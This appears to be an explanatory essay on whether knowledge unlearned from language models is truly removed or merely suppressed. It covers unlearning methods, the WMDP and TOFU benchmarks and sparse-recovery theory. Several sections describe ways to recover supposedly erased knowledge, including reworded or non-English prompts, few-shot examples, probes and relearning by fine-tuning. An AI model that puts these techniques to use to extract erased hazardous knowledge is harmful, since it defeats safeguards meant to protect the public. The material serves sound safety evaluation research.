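# Recoverability as a test of whether unlearned knowledge is gone from a language model

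## What would it mean for a model to have lost a piece of knowledge?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The forget set is the material the model should lose, and the retain set is the material on which it should stay unchanged. Interest in unlearning began around 2016, when engineers and policymakers wanted a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law without scrapping a whole model each time one person asked for deletion. It has since spread to large language models and to purposes that have little to do with privacy.

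A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure turns a text into layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same from one text to the next. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by working through an enormous body of text and adjusting them slightly to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen body of text, after the main training (pretraining).

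Training doesn't store a piece of knowledge as a separate entry that someone could later find and delete. An engineer can remove a sentence from the training text before training starts, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly pick out the weights that hold it afterwards. Training a new model from scratch without the unwanted text would work, but few developers could afford to do this for every removal request. Most unlearning methods therefore edit the finished model.

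People want different things from unlearning. Someone who invokes a right to deletion may care mainly that their data no longer affect the weights. The owner of a song or a book wants the model to stop reproducing it, but *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) points out that such an owner usually cannot say which documents, quotations or near-copies in a trillion-word corpus enable the model to do so. With hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the worry is that someone will work hard to extract it.

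### The main families of method

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next word. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set and raises the loss, so the target answers become improbable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that an example the model has already lost can go on pushing the weights about as hard as before, until the model produces gibberish on everything. Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

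$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

over the forget set, where π is the probability that the edited model gives to the target answer y after the question x, π₀ is the probability before unlearning, and β is a positive setting. As the ratio falls towards zero the loss flattens out and the push fades. Zhang and colleagues proved that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.

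*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on a model's activations instead of its answers. RMU fixes one random direction at the start, then fine-tunes three neighbouring layers so that the activations on hazardous text move towards a point far out in that direction. The later layers then receive scrambled input whenever the hazardous subject comes up. A second term in the loss keeps the activations on ordinary text near their old values. Li and colleagues acknowledged that changing only three layers perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

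*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts unlearning methods by what their designers intend. It puts gradient ascent and NPO among those meant to remove knowledge, and RMU among those meant to suppress it. However, it finds no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent removes any knowledge, and growing evidence that it often only suppresses it.

### Two test beds: WMDP and TOFU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-option questions that experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, so that publishing them does not reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. Random guessing scores 25%. The unlearning method RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style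 test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Most unlearning papers report results like these as success.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, trades realism for control. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, starting from set attributes such as birthplace, birth year and the parents' occupations. They fine-tuned models on all 200 authors and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20. Because the authors are fictitious, the fine-tuning is the only source of the facts, and anyone can train a second model on the remaining authors alone. That second model is a reference model, meaning a comparable model trained without the target material. (Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is nearly the opposite.) WMDP has no such reference model because its knowledge is scattered through the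 pretraining text.

For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compared the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded right answer. They then tested statistically whether these ratios had the same distribution in the unlearned model and the reference model. Even when the model had to forget only two fictional authors, the test distinguished the unlearned model from the reference model for all four baseline methods. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls their benchmark, TOFU, the de facto testbed of the field. However, TOFU's facts are taught by fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to remove. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found some methods far more effective against fine-tuned facts than against facts from pretraining.

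### Three claims about one birthplace

Suppose a TOFU-like collection includes a novelist, Kaarel Tammsoo, who was born in Tartu, Estonia. An engineer fine-tunes a model on the collection, applies an unlearning method to Tammsoo's profile, and claims that the birthplace is gone. This claim could mean at least three things.

Losing a piece of knowledge could mean that **the model does not say it**. Someone asks where Tammsoo was born, and the model declines to answer, names another town or babbles. This is easy to check, but it is weak evidence because the information often remains in the model. Maini and colleagues tried one baseline that trains the model to reply that it does not know, and they ask how anyone could tell from such a reply whether the information is gone. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested models after unlearning and found that rewording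 the questions in simple ways, or putting five worked examples before them, raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases.

A stronger reading is that **the model cannot be made to reveal it**, so no rewording, translation, inspection of activations or further training brings out "Tartu". Such a claim is always limited by which methods people try and for how long. Deeb and Roger concede that this kind of loss may be all anyone needs for hazardous knowledge, but they doubt that researchers can measure it well, since resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

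Or the engineer might mean that **the model is as if it had never learned it**. Deeb and Roger give this an exact form. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, let θ be the weights after training, and let U be the unlearning process. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

that is, the weights after unlearning share no information with the answer. Imagine a second training run in which the profile gave Pärnu as the birthplace. After successful unlearning, the two sets of weights should differ only by the ordinary randomness of training. The goal that Maini and colleagues set is more demanding, because they want a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. A model that babbles at every mention of Tammsoo could meet the first standard and would plainly fail the second, since a model that had never heard of him would answer in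 normal sentences.

A model can produce a fact it never learned, and a test of unlearning has to allow for that. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to write author profiles with names that suit the author's place of birth, so a model that never saw a profile might still guess Estonia from the surname, and possibly Tartu. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of him from the training data and still get a model that can draw something very like him. Roger, in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, adds that removal cannot prevent a capable model from working out the knowledge again or picking it up from the prompt.

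Two words mark the difference that matters. Suppression means that the model stops expressing the knowledge, which is still recoverable from it. Removal means that the model gives no more help in recovering the knowledge than one that never learned it. (Bogen and colleagues draw the line slightly elsewhere: for them removal concerns the influence of particular training data, and suppression covers any control of outputs, including filters outside the model.)

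### What "recoverable" means

Knowledge is recoverable from a model if a stated class of procedures, within a stated budget, obtains it from that model beyond what the same procedures obtain from the reference model. In symbols, with M the unlearned model and R the reference model,

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\mathrm{acc}_V(A(M))\;-\;\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\mathrm{acc}_V(A(R))\;>\;\tau .$$

Here 𝒜_B is the class of procedures that fit the budget B, acc is the share of correct answers on the set V of held-out facts, and τ is the threshold the difference must pass. Without any one of these parts, the word is useless or can mean whatever the speaker likes.

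Whether knowledge counts as lost can depend on the class of procedures used to try to recover it. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models that had forgotten facts in the languages used for unlearning still gave substantial access to them through other languages. For example, Tammsoo's birthplace might be recoverable with Finnish prompts but not with English ones. The class can also include probes, which are small predictors trained on a model's activations to detect what they encode, and relearning, which is further training that brings the target knowledge back. Li and colleagues found that probes on RMU models scored barely above chance, but a model unlearned with an early version of RMU regained its performance when they fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text.

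The *recovery budget* is the data, compute, access and number of attempts allowed to whoever tries to recover the knowledge. With unlimited attempts, anyone can get "Tartu" out of almost any model by having it list the towns of Estonia. An attacker with unlimited data and compute doesn't need the old model at all, because they can train a new one.

*The threshold on held-out facts.* If the relearning text includes Tammsoo's birthplace, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the knowledge survived unlearning. The tester therefore needs held-out facts, which are target facts that are used only for testing and neither appear in the relearning text nor can be inferred from it. Deeb and Roger split the facts to be forgotten into two groups, retrained the unlearned model on one group and asked about the other. The test needs a threshold because a small gain could be due to chance. With 157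 questions in a group and two runs, they put their margin of error at up to 5.5 percentage points, which is more than a gain of three points.

A recovery test needs a reference model that never learned the facts, because without one, teaching a fact counts as recovering it. Even with held-out facts, retraining can raise a score by making the model better at the question format, or because the tester reports the best of many runs. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never been trained on them scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, on questions where guessing gives 25%. Without this comparison, an unlearned model that scored 31% would seem to retain some knowledge of the birth years. Earlier studies often counted the training steps needed for the knowledge to return, but Deeb and Roger object that this count alone can't distinguish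 hidden knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

Under this definition, one successful recovery shows that the knowledge was still there, but failed attempts don't prove that it was removed, because a procedure or budget that wasn't tried might still recover it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their own test could miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network.

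Other papers use "recoverability" more narrowly, as a measure of what a model outputs in response to prompts. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a model can still reproduce, paraphrase or entail the target facts. *Cascade* (2026) tracks the probability of the target answer, the word overlap between that answer and the model's output, and how easily prompts extract the answer.

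### Superposition

Knowledge might outlast unlearning partly because of how networks seem to store information. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is about Estonia", and researchers usually model it as a direction in the activations. Suppose the activations are a dot on a sheet of paper and each feature is an arrow from the centre. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but five fit if they can meet at other angles, like the points of a star. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. If only one feature is active, the dot lies along its arrow, so you can tell which feature it is. If two are active, the dot may land exactly where a third feature alone would have put it. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once. A list of feature values is k-sparse if at most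 k of them are non-zero.

A decoder is any procedure that reads feature values from activations. The simplest kind computes one weighted sum per feature. A feature that can be read this way is linearly accessible. On the star, a weighted sum aimed at one arrow gives a false reading of about 0.3 whenever the arrow next to it is fully active, but a decoder that assumes a single active feature avoids this error. A simple probe can therefore miss a feature, or read it imprecisely, where a better decoder would succeed. Results from the mathematics of sparse recovery give conditions under which this kind of decoding must work. "Recoverability theory" is a label for combining those results with the experimental evidence on unlearning, not the name of an established school. Whether the mathematics describes real language models is an empirical question.

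## When can a compressed sparse signal be recovered, and by what kind of decoder?

Suppose one layer of a model has d activations and stores m features, where m is larger than d. Write x for the list of m feature values and y for the list of d activations. If each feature has its own direction, and the layer adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value, then

$$y = Ax = x_1a_1+x_2a_2+\dots+x_ma_m .$$

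A is a grid of numbers with d rows and m columns, and its i-th column, a_i, is the direction of feature i. Decoding means recovering x from y. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many lists x produce the same y. But if x is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of the m features are active, there may be only one candidate that is sparse enough.

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a sparse signal can be recovered from few measurements. Its best-known use is in medical scanning, where a good image has to come from limited data. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho laid the foundations between 2004 and 2006. In *Robust uncertainty principles* (2006), Candès, Romberg and Tao showed how to rebuild a signal of length N made of k spikes exactly from a number of frequency samples proportional to k log N. Donoho showed in *Compressed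 Sensing* (2006) that for certain classes of images, the number of measurements needs to grow only as the fourth root of the number of pixels, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The results below assume that A is known and the equation is exact. The first assumption holds for a scanner, whose designer chooses A, but not for a language model, where training determines A and no one observes it.

### Three features in a plane

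The smallest useful example has two activations and three features, with directions

$$a_1=(1,\,0),\quad a_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

These are three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the same arrangement in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and researchers have also observed it in small trained networks. For example, feature 1 could be "this text is about a novelist", feature 2 "this text is a question" and feature 3 "the person was born in Tartu".

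If only one feature is active, y lies on the line through that feature's arrow. The three lines meet only at the centre, so the position of y determines which feature is active and what its value is, even if the value is negative.

When two features are active, y may not determine which ones, because the three arrows sum to zero. Adding the same number to all three feature values therefore leaves y unchanged. For example, (1, 1, 0), in which features 1 and 2 are on, gives the same activations as (0, 0, −1), in which only feature 3 is on, with a negative value. If values can be negative, no decoder can distinguish the two. If they can't, y is no longer ambiguous, because the arrows cut the plane into three wedges and only the two features whose arrows border the wedge containing y can have produced it.

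Even that rule fails when three features are active, because the list (1, 1, 1) gives y = 0, the same value the layer holds when no features are active.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Every k-sparse x is the only k-sparse list that fits its y if and only if every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted combination of those columns is zero only when all the weights are zero.

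The condition is enough because if two different k-sparse lists x and x′ gave the same y, then A(x − x′) would be 0. The difference x − x′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so 2k columns or fewer would combine to zero, which the condition forbids. The condition is also necessary. Candes and Tao (2004) point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that if 2k columns do combine to zero, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two sparse descriptions of the same y. For example, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 gives the lists (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1).

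Any two of the three arrows are independent, so the rule guarantees recovery for k = 1. For k = 2, the rule requires four independent columns, but a plane can contain at most two. Recovery with two active features worked only because negative values were not allowed, which ruled out the other possible lists.

Independence is a yes-or-no property, and columns that are only just independent are useless in practice, since the slightest error in y would confuse them. For large grids it is also intractable to check, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, note. Candes and Tao introduced a graded version, the restricted isometry property. For each s, let δₛ be the smallest number for which

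$$(1-\delta_s)\,\lVert x\rVert^2\;\le\;\lVert Ax\rVert^2\;\le\;(1+\delta_s)\,\lVert x\rVert^2$$

holds for every s-sparse x, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A small δₛ means that A nearly preserves the length of every s-sparse list. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no 2k-sparse list except zero can collapse to nothing, and the uniqueness rule follows.

For the three arrows, δ₁ = 0 because each has length one. The lists (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) both have squared length 2, and their images have squared lengths 1 and 3. So A can halve a squared length or raise it by half, and δ₂ = 1/2. Since A maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, δ₃ = 1.

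A large A with good values of δ is hard to construct deliberately but easy to generate at random. If the entries of A are random draws from a normal distribution, the property holds with overwhelming probability once d is of order k log(m/k). The required d grows only logarithmically with the number of features m, so a layer of modest width could hold a very large number of features, provided few are active at once.

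### Finding the sparse answer

A unique answer can still be very hard to find. The obvious method is to try every set of k features and see which one fits, but with a million features and 50 active, there are about 3 × 10²³⁵ sets to try. Candes and Tao note that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist.

The standard way round this is ℓ₁ minimization. Among all lists that satisfy Ax = y, the decoder picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, |x₁| + … + |xₘ|. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) state in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* that if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below 1, the list with the smallest total size is exactly the k-sparse list that produced y.

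The three arrows show why minimizing total size favours sparse lists. Every list that fits y is the true list with some number t added to all three entries. Starting from (1, 0, 0), a negative t shrinks one entry but moves the other two away from zero, so the total size rises. Here ℓ₁ minimization amounts to subtracting the median of the three values from each of them or, with negative values ruled out, subtracting the smallest. The table compares these two decoders with a simpler one, which takes the dot product of y with each feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero.

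| True values | Weighted sums, negatives set to zero | ℓ₁, any sign allowed | ℓ₁, no negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, −0.4) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, the weighted sums miss feature 2, although the activations determine its value exactly. In the third row, ℓ₁ minimization without the sign rule returns a definite but wrong answer, so a more elaborate decoder helps only if its assumptions are right. In the last row, y does not contain the information, so no decoder can recover it.

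The first row also shows that the condition on δ is sufficient but not necessary. For k = 1 the sum is 0 + 1/2 + 1, well above 1, yet ℓ₁ minimization still works. With half as many dimensions as features, Candes and Tao proved exact recovery only when fewer than 0.023% of the features are active, but in their numerical experiments it worked up to about 17%.

### Noise

Real activations contain more than a sum of features, so a more realistic equation is y = Ax + e, where e is noise of total size at most ε. Candes and colleagues changed the decoder to accept any list that fits y to within ε, still choosing the one with the smallest total size. They proved that its error is then at most Cε, so a little noise causes only a limited error. The constant C is about 8.8 if δ₄ₖ = 1/5 and about 10.5 if δ₄ₖ = 1/4.

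They also proved a version for lists that are only approximately sparse, with k large entries and many small ones. The error then has a second part, proportional to the total size of the small entries divided by √k. This version matters for language models because nobody expects all the inactive features to be exactly zero.

No method can do fundamentally better than an error proportional to the noise. Candes and colleagues compare their decoder with an imaginary one that is given in advance which features are active. Even this decoder would have an error about the size of the noise.

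### Four ways to erase a feature

Suppose an engineer wants to erase feature 3, "born in Tartu", and keep features 1 and 2. At least four things might pass for erasing it, and they have very different results.

**Silencing the readout.** Later layers read feature 3 through a weighted sum of the activations. The engineer suppresses the feature by setting those weights to zero. The model can no longer act on it, so it stops answering "Tartu". The activations y don't change, so anyone who can see them can recover feature 3 as easily as before.

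**Projecting out the direction.** The engineer subtracts from y the part that lies along a₃. Feature 3 now contributes nothing, so the knowledge is gone and no decoder can recover it from this layer. However, the subtraction also changes the other two arrows. a₁ becomes (3/4, −√3/4) and a₂ becomes (−3/4, √3/4), which are exact opposites. Only the difference between features 1 and 2 survives, so the engineer also loses some information they meant to keep. For example, a question about a novelist, with both features fully on, now gives the same activations as a text with neither.

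The engineer also has to project out the right direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction along which a layer writes a feature from the direction along which a probe reads it. They construct a layer in which every feature is linearly accessible even though its two directions are nearly at right angles. If the engineer trained a probe to find "the Tartu direction" in such a layer and projected that out, most of the direction along which the layer writes the feature would remain.

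**Setting the column to zero** changes A itself, so feature 3 never enters the sum and the activations become x₁a₁ + x₂a₂. Since a₁ and a₂ are independent directions in the plane, simple weighted sums of the activations recover both remaining features exactly. Feature 3 is gone, and features 1 and 2 are easier to read than before. Projection, by contrast, acts on y, after the contributions have already mixed. Of these edits, setting the column to zero requires the most knowledge of the network, because the engineer must find whatever computes feature 3 and writes it into the layer.

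**Shrinking the column.** An imperfect version of the same edit might leave a₃ at 5% of its length. A probe that has not been adjusted now reads 0.05 where it used to read 1, and a test with any ordinary threshold would report that the feature is absent. Without noise, multiplying by 20 restores the value perfectly. With noise of size 0.01, and feature 3 the only active feature, the same multiplication turns the noise into an error of

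$$\frac{0.01}{0.05}=0.2 ,$$

which still leaves a value of 1 easy to tell from 0. If the noise were 0.05, the error would be as large as the value itself and a single reading would be worthless. Someone with a larger recovery budget could take more readings. If the noise is independent from one prompt to the next, averaging over 25 prompts cuts an error of 0.2 to about 0.04.

Whether a feature can be recovered after an edit depends less on how much the edit shrank it than on how large the remainder is compared with the noise and how many attempts an attacker gets.

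### Linear decoding needs more room

ℓ₁ minimization searches for an answer afresh for each y, whereas a linear decoder applies the same weighted sums to every input. Most probes are of this kind, and so, roughly, is a single neuron in the next layer.

In the three-arrow example, suppose a set of weights reads feature 1 correctly, giving 1 when only that feature is on. Because the arrows sum to zero, the readings for the three features, each on alone, must also sum to zero. The false readings for features 2 and 3 must therefore add up to −1. If the weights give 0 for feature 2, they give −1 for feature 3, and no choice of weights makes both false readings smaller than one half in size.

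Garg and colleagues asked how this limitation grows with the number of features. They call features linearly represented if y = Ax, and linearly accessible if, in addition, a weighted sum of the entries of y can recover each feature to within some tolerance ε for every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1. Many earlier papers don't distinguish the two. If any decoder is allowed, the classical theory shows that d of order k log(m/k) is enough. For a linear decoder, Garg and colleagues proved that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that order k² log m is enough.

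The table puts in a million features with 50 active at once, using natural logarithms and setting all unknown constants to one.

| Decoder | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Any decoder, sufficient | k log(m/k) | about 495 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 6,300 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | about 34,500 |

These numbers show only how the requirements scale. If k doubles to 100, the figure for an unrestricted decoder slightly less than doubles, to about 920, while the minimum for a linear decoder more than triples, to about 20,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare these last two figures with a typical layer width of 4,096, which lies between them, and conclude that such a layer has room for nonlinear but not linear recovery. That conclusion relies too heavily on the constants. The explicit constants in the proof that order k² log m is enough give about 645,000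 dimensions, not 34,500, for k = 50, a tolerance of one half and a 1% chance that the random construction fails.

The lower bound has a limited range too. Garg and colleagues proved it for tolerances above k^{3/2}√5/√m. For these values of m and k, that threshold is 0.79, which is too loose to be of much interest. They also proved a version for features that are either on or off, where the decoder only has to separate the two cases, and this version covers the example.

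### Where the square comes from

The upper bound comes from giving each of the m features a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, any two of these directions are almost at right angles, and their overlap is at most some small number μ once d is of order log m/μ². If each feature is read with its own direction, each of the k active features adds a false reading of at most μ, so the total error is at most kμ. Keeping this below ε requires μ to be as small as ε/k, which makes d of order k² log m/ε². The k is squared because all k false readings might have the same sign.

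The lower bound shows that no arrangement can avoid this. If bᵢ denotes the weights of the probe that reads feature i, the readings bᵢ·aⱼ form a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature, and the off-diagonal entries are interference. Because the vectors bᵢ and aⱼ have only d dimensions, the table's rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank.

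So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k+1) features (about 5,000 in the example) contains at least one pair with interference above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are many such pairs overall. There are enough that at least 2k different features each interfere with the same probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these push the probe's reading in the same direction, and switching on only k of those produces a false reading larger than ε. The decoder therefore fails on at least one permitted input.

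Garg and colleagues proved that adding a threshold and a monotonic activation function, as a real neuron does, doesn't change the bound for on/off features. A monotonic function always gives a larger output for a larger input, so it keeps the readings in the same order. It therefore cannot separate "on" from "off" where a cut-off on the weighted sum could not.

### Typical inputs are easier

The quadratic cost comes from demanding that the decoder work on every combination of k features, including the most unlucky. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Fix one set S of at most k active features without looking at the directions, and then draw all the directions at random. If there is no noise, the weighted sums read all m features to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as soon as

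$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This is of order k log m, without the square, because false readings with random signs mostly cancel. In d dimensions a typical overlap has a size of about 1/√d, and k of them with random signs add up to about √k/√d, so keeping the sum small takes a d proportional to k. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to k/√d, and d would have to be proportional to k².

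For the million features with 50 active, a tolerance of one half and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's bound gives about 7,600 dimensions, including constants. The guarantee that covers every combination gives 645,000. Vompa also allows for noise, but the noise must shrink slowly as the number of features grows.

If a model's directions are close to random, a good linear probe should find most features on most inputs, so its failure is at least some evidence that a feature is missing. But the directions in a trained network are not random. Vompa mentions that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can end up with similar directions, and concedes that the link to real language models is speculative. Unlearning is another reason for caution, because it deliberately changes the network and may well leave the target feature in a less typical position than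 chance would.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The layer left over after projecting out feature 3 gives a clean case in which a linear readout scores badly on information that is still there. Only the difference x₁ − x₂ survives in it. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement for two on/off features that are independently active with probability p. The best weighted sum explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A decoder that takes the positive part of the difference as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2 explains a share of

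$$1-\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 99% when each feature is active 1% of the time. It goes wrong only when both are on. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe need not mean that the feature is absent. (A probe that only had to say whether feature 1 is on could put a cut-off on the same weighted sum and would do well here, so the result depends on what the probe is asked to predict.)

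Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found failures of the on-or-off kind. In their simplest experiment, three features share two dimensions, and a probe must predict whether feature 1 is above one half. The training examples contain features 1 and 2 together, or 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe can do well on these examples by using the presence of feature 2 as a clue, but it then fails when features 1 and 3 appear together. An ℓ₁ decoder that is given the true directions doesn't learn this shortcut, because it solves each input separately. In larger versions, with up to 10,000 features, accuracy on new combinations with this decoder was about 97% at every size.

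That decoder was given A, which someone testing a real model would have to estimate. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the decoder learn the directions from data, it still beat the linear probe with up to 500 features, by 92% to 83%. With 5,000 features it learned largely wrong directions, and its advantage disappeared. On activations from a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8% against 95.6% for linear probes, but that test included no new combinations. So a sparse decoder's failure doesn't prove absence either, since its directions may be wrong.

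A probe can also succeed on something the model never learned to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and others that in suitable random networks, without any training, a weighted sum can read off whether any two given input features are both on. This is another reason to run the same probe on a reference model.

When Li and colleagues ran probes on models unlearned with RMU, the probes scored near chance. These scores rule out an easy readout of the hazardous knowledge from the activations they examined, but the knowledge could still be present if its direction had shrunk, other features interfered with it, or the probe was trained on the wrong combinations. To show that a feature is gone from a layer, a tester would need to show that texts differing only in that feature produce the same activations, up to noise that no realistic number of attempts could average away.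 Even then, the result would apply only to the layer and texts tested.

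## Do language models store knowledge in a form the theory describes?

Getting from the mathematics of sparse recovery to hidden knowledge in an unlearned model takes an argument with four premises:

1. The model carries its knowledge in sparse features that share dimensions.
2. Unlearning leaves most of that structure in place.
3. The features are sparse enough, and their directions different enough, for some decoder to recover them.
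4. Someone who wants the knowledge can find that decoder.

If all four premises hold, a model that no longer answers "Tartu" may still contain Tammsoo's birthplace in recoverable form. The premise that unlearning leaves the structure in place may be true for some methods and models and false for others, so only experiments can settle it. The other three are about how language models work in general, and in the autumn of 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about whether features share dimensions at all.

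### Neurons and superposition

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds a vector to it. Neurons produce much of what the layers add. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream.

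Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) observed that some neurons stand for one recognisable feature, but that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Small networks that they trained on artificial features did store features this way.

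Evidence from language models was more mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes restricted to a few neurons. Early layers seemed to represent many features through combinations of neurons, as superposition predicts, while middle layers seemed to dedicate neurons to some broader features of the context.

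### The dispute of 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and many others had misread the original evidence. He had helped find that evidence in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. In 2019, he and Chris Olah traced a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

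He also retrained InceptionV1 with a newer, improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room makes a network mix unrelated features, the small versions should have mixed them. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds. This is the strongest part of his case because it directly tests a prediction of superposition, though only in an image model.

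For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

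Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), citing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. It also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the audit, since someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

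Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was lenient because the comparison passages were random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

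*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The reply also found that the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

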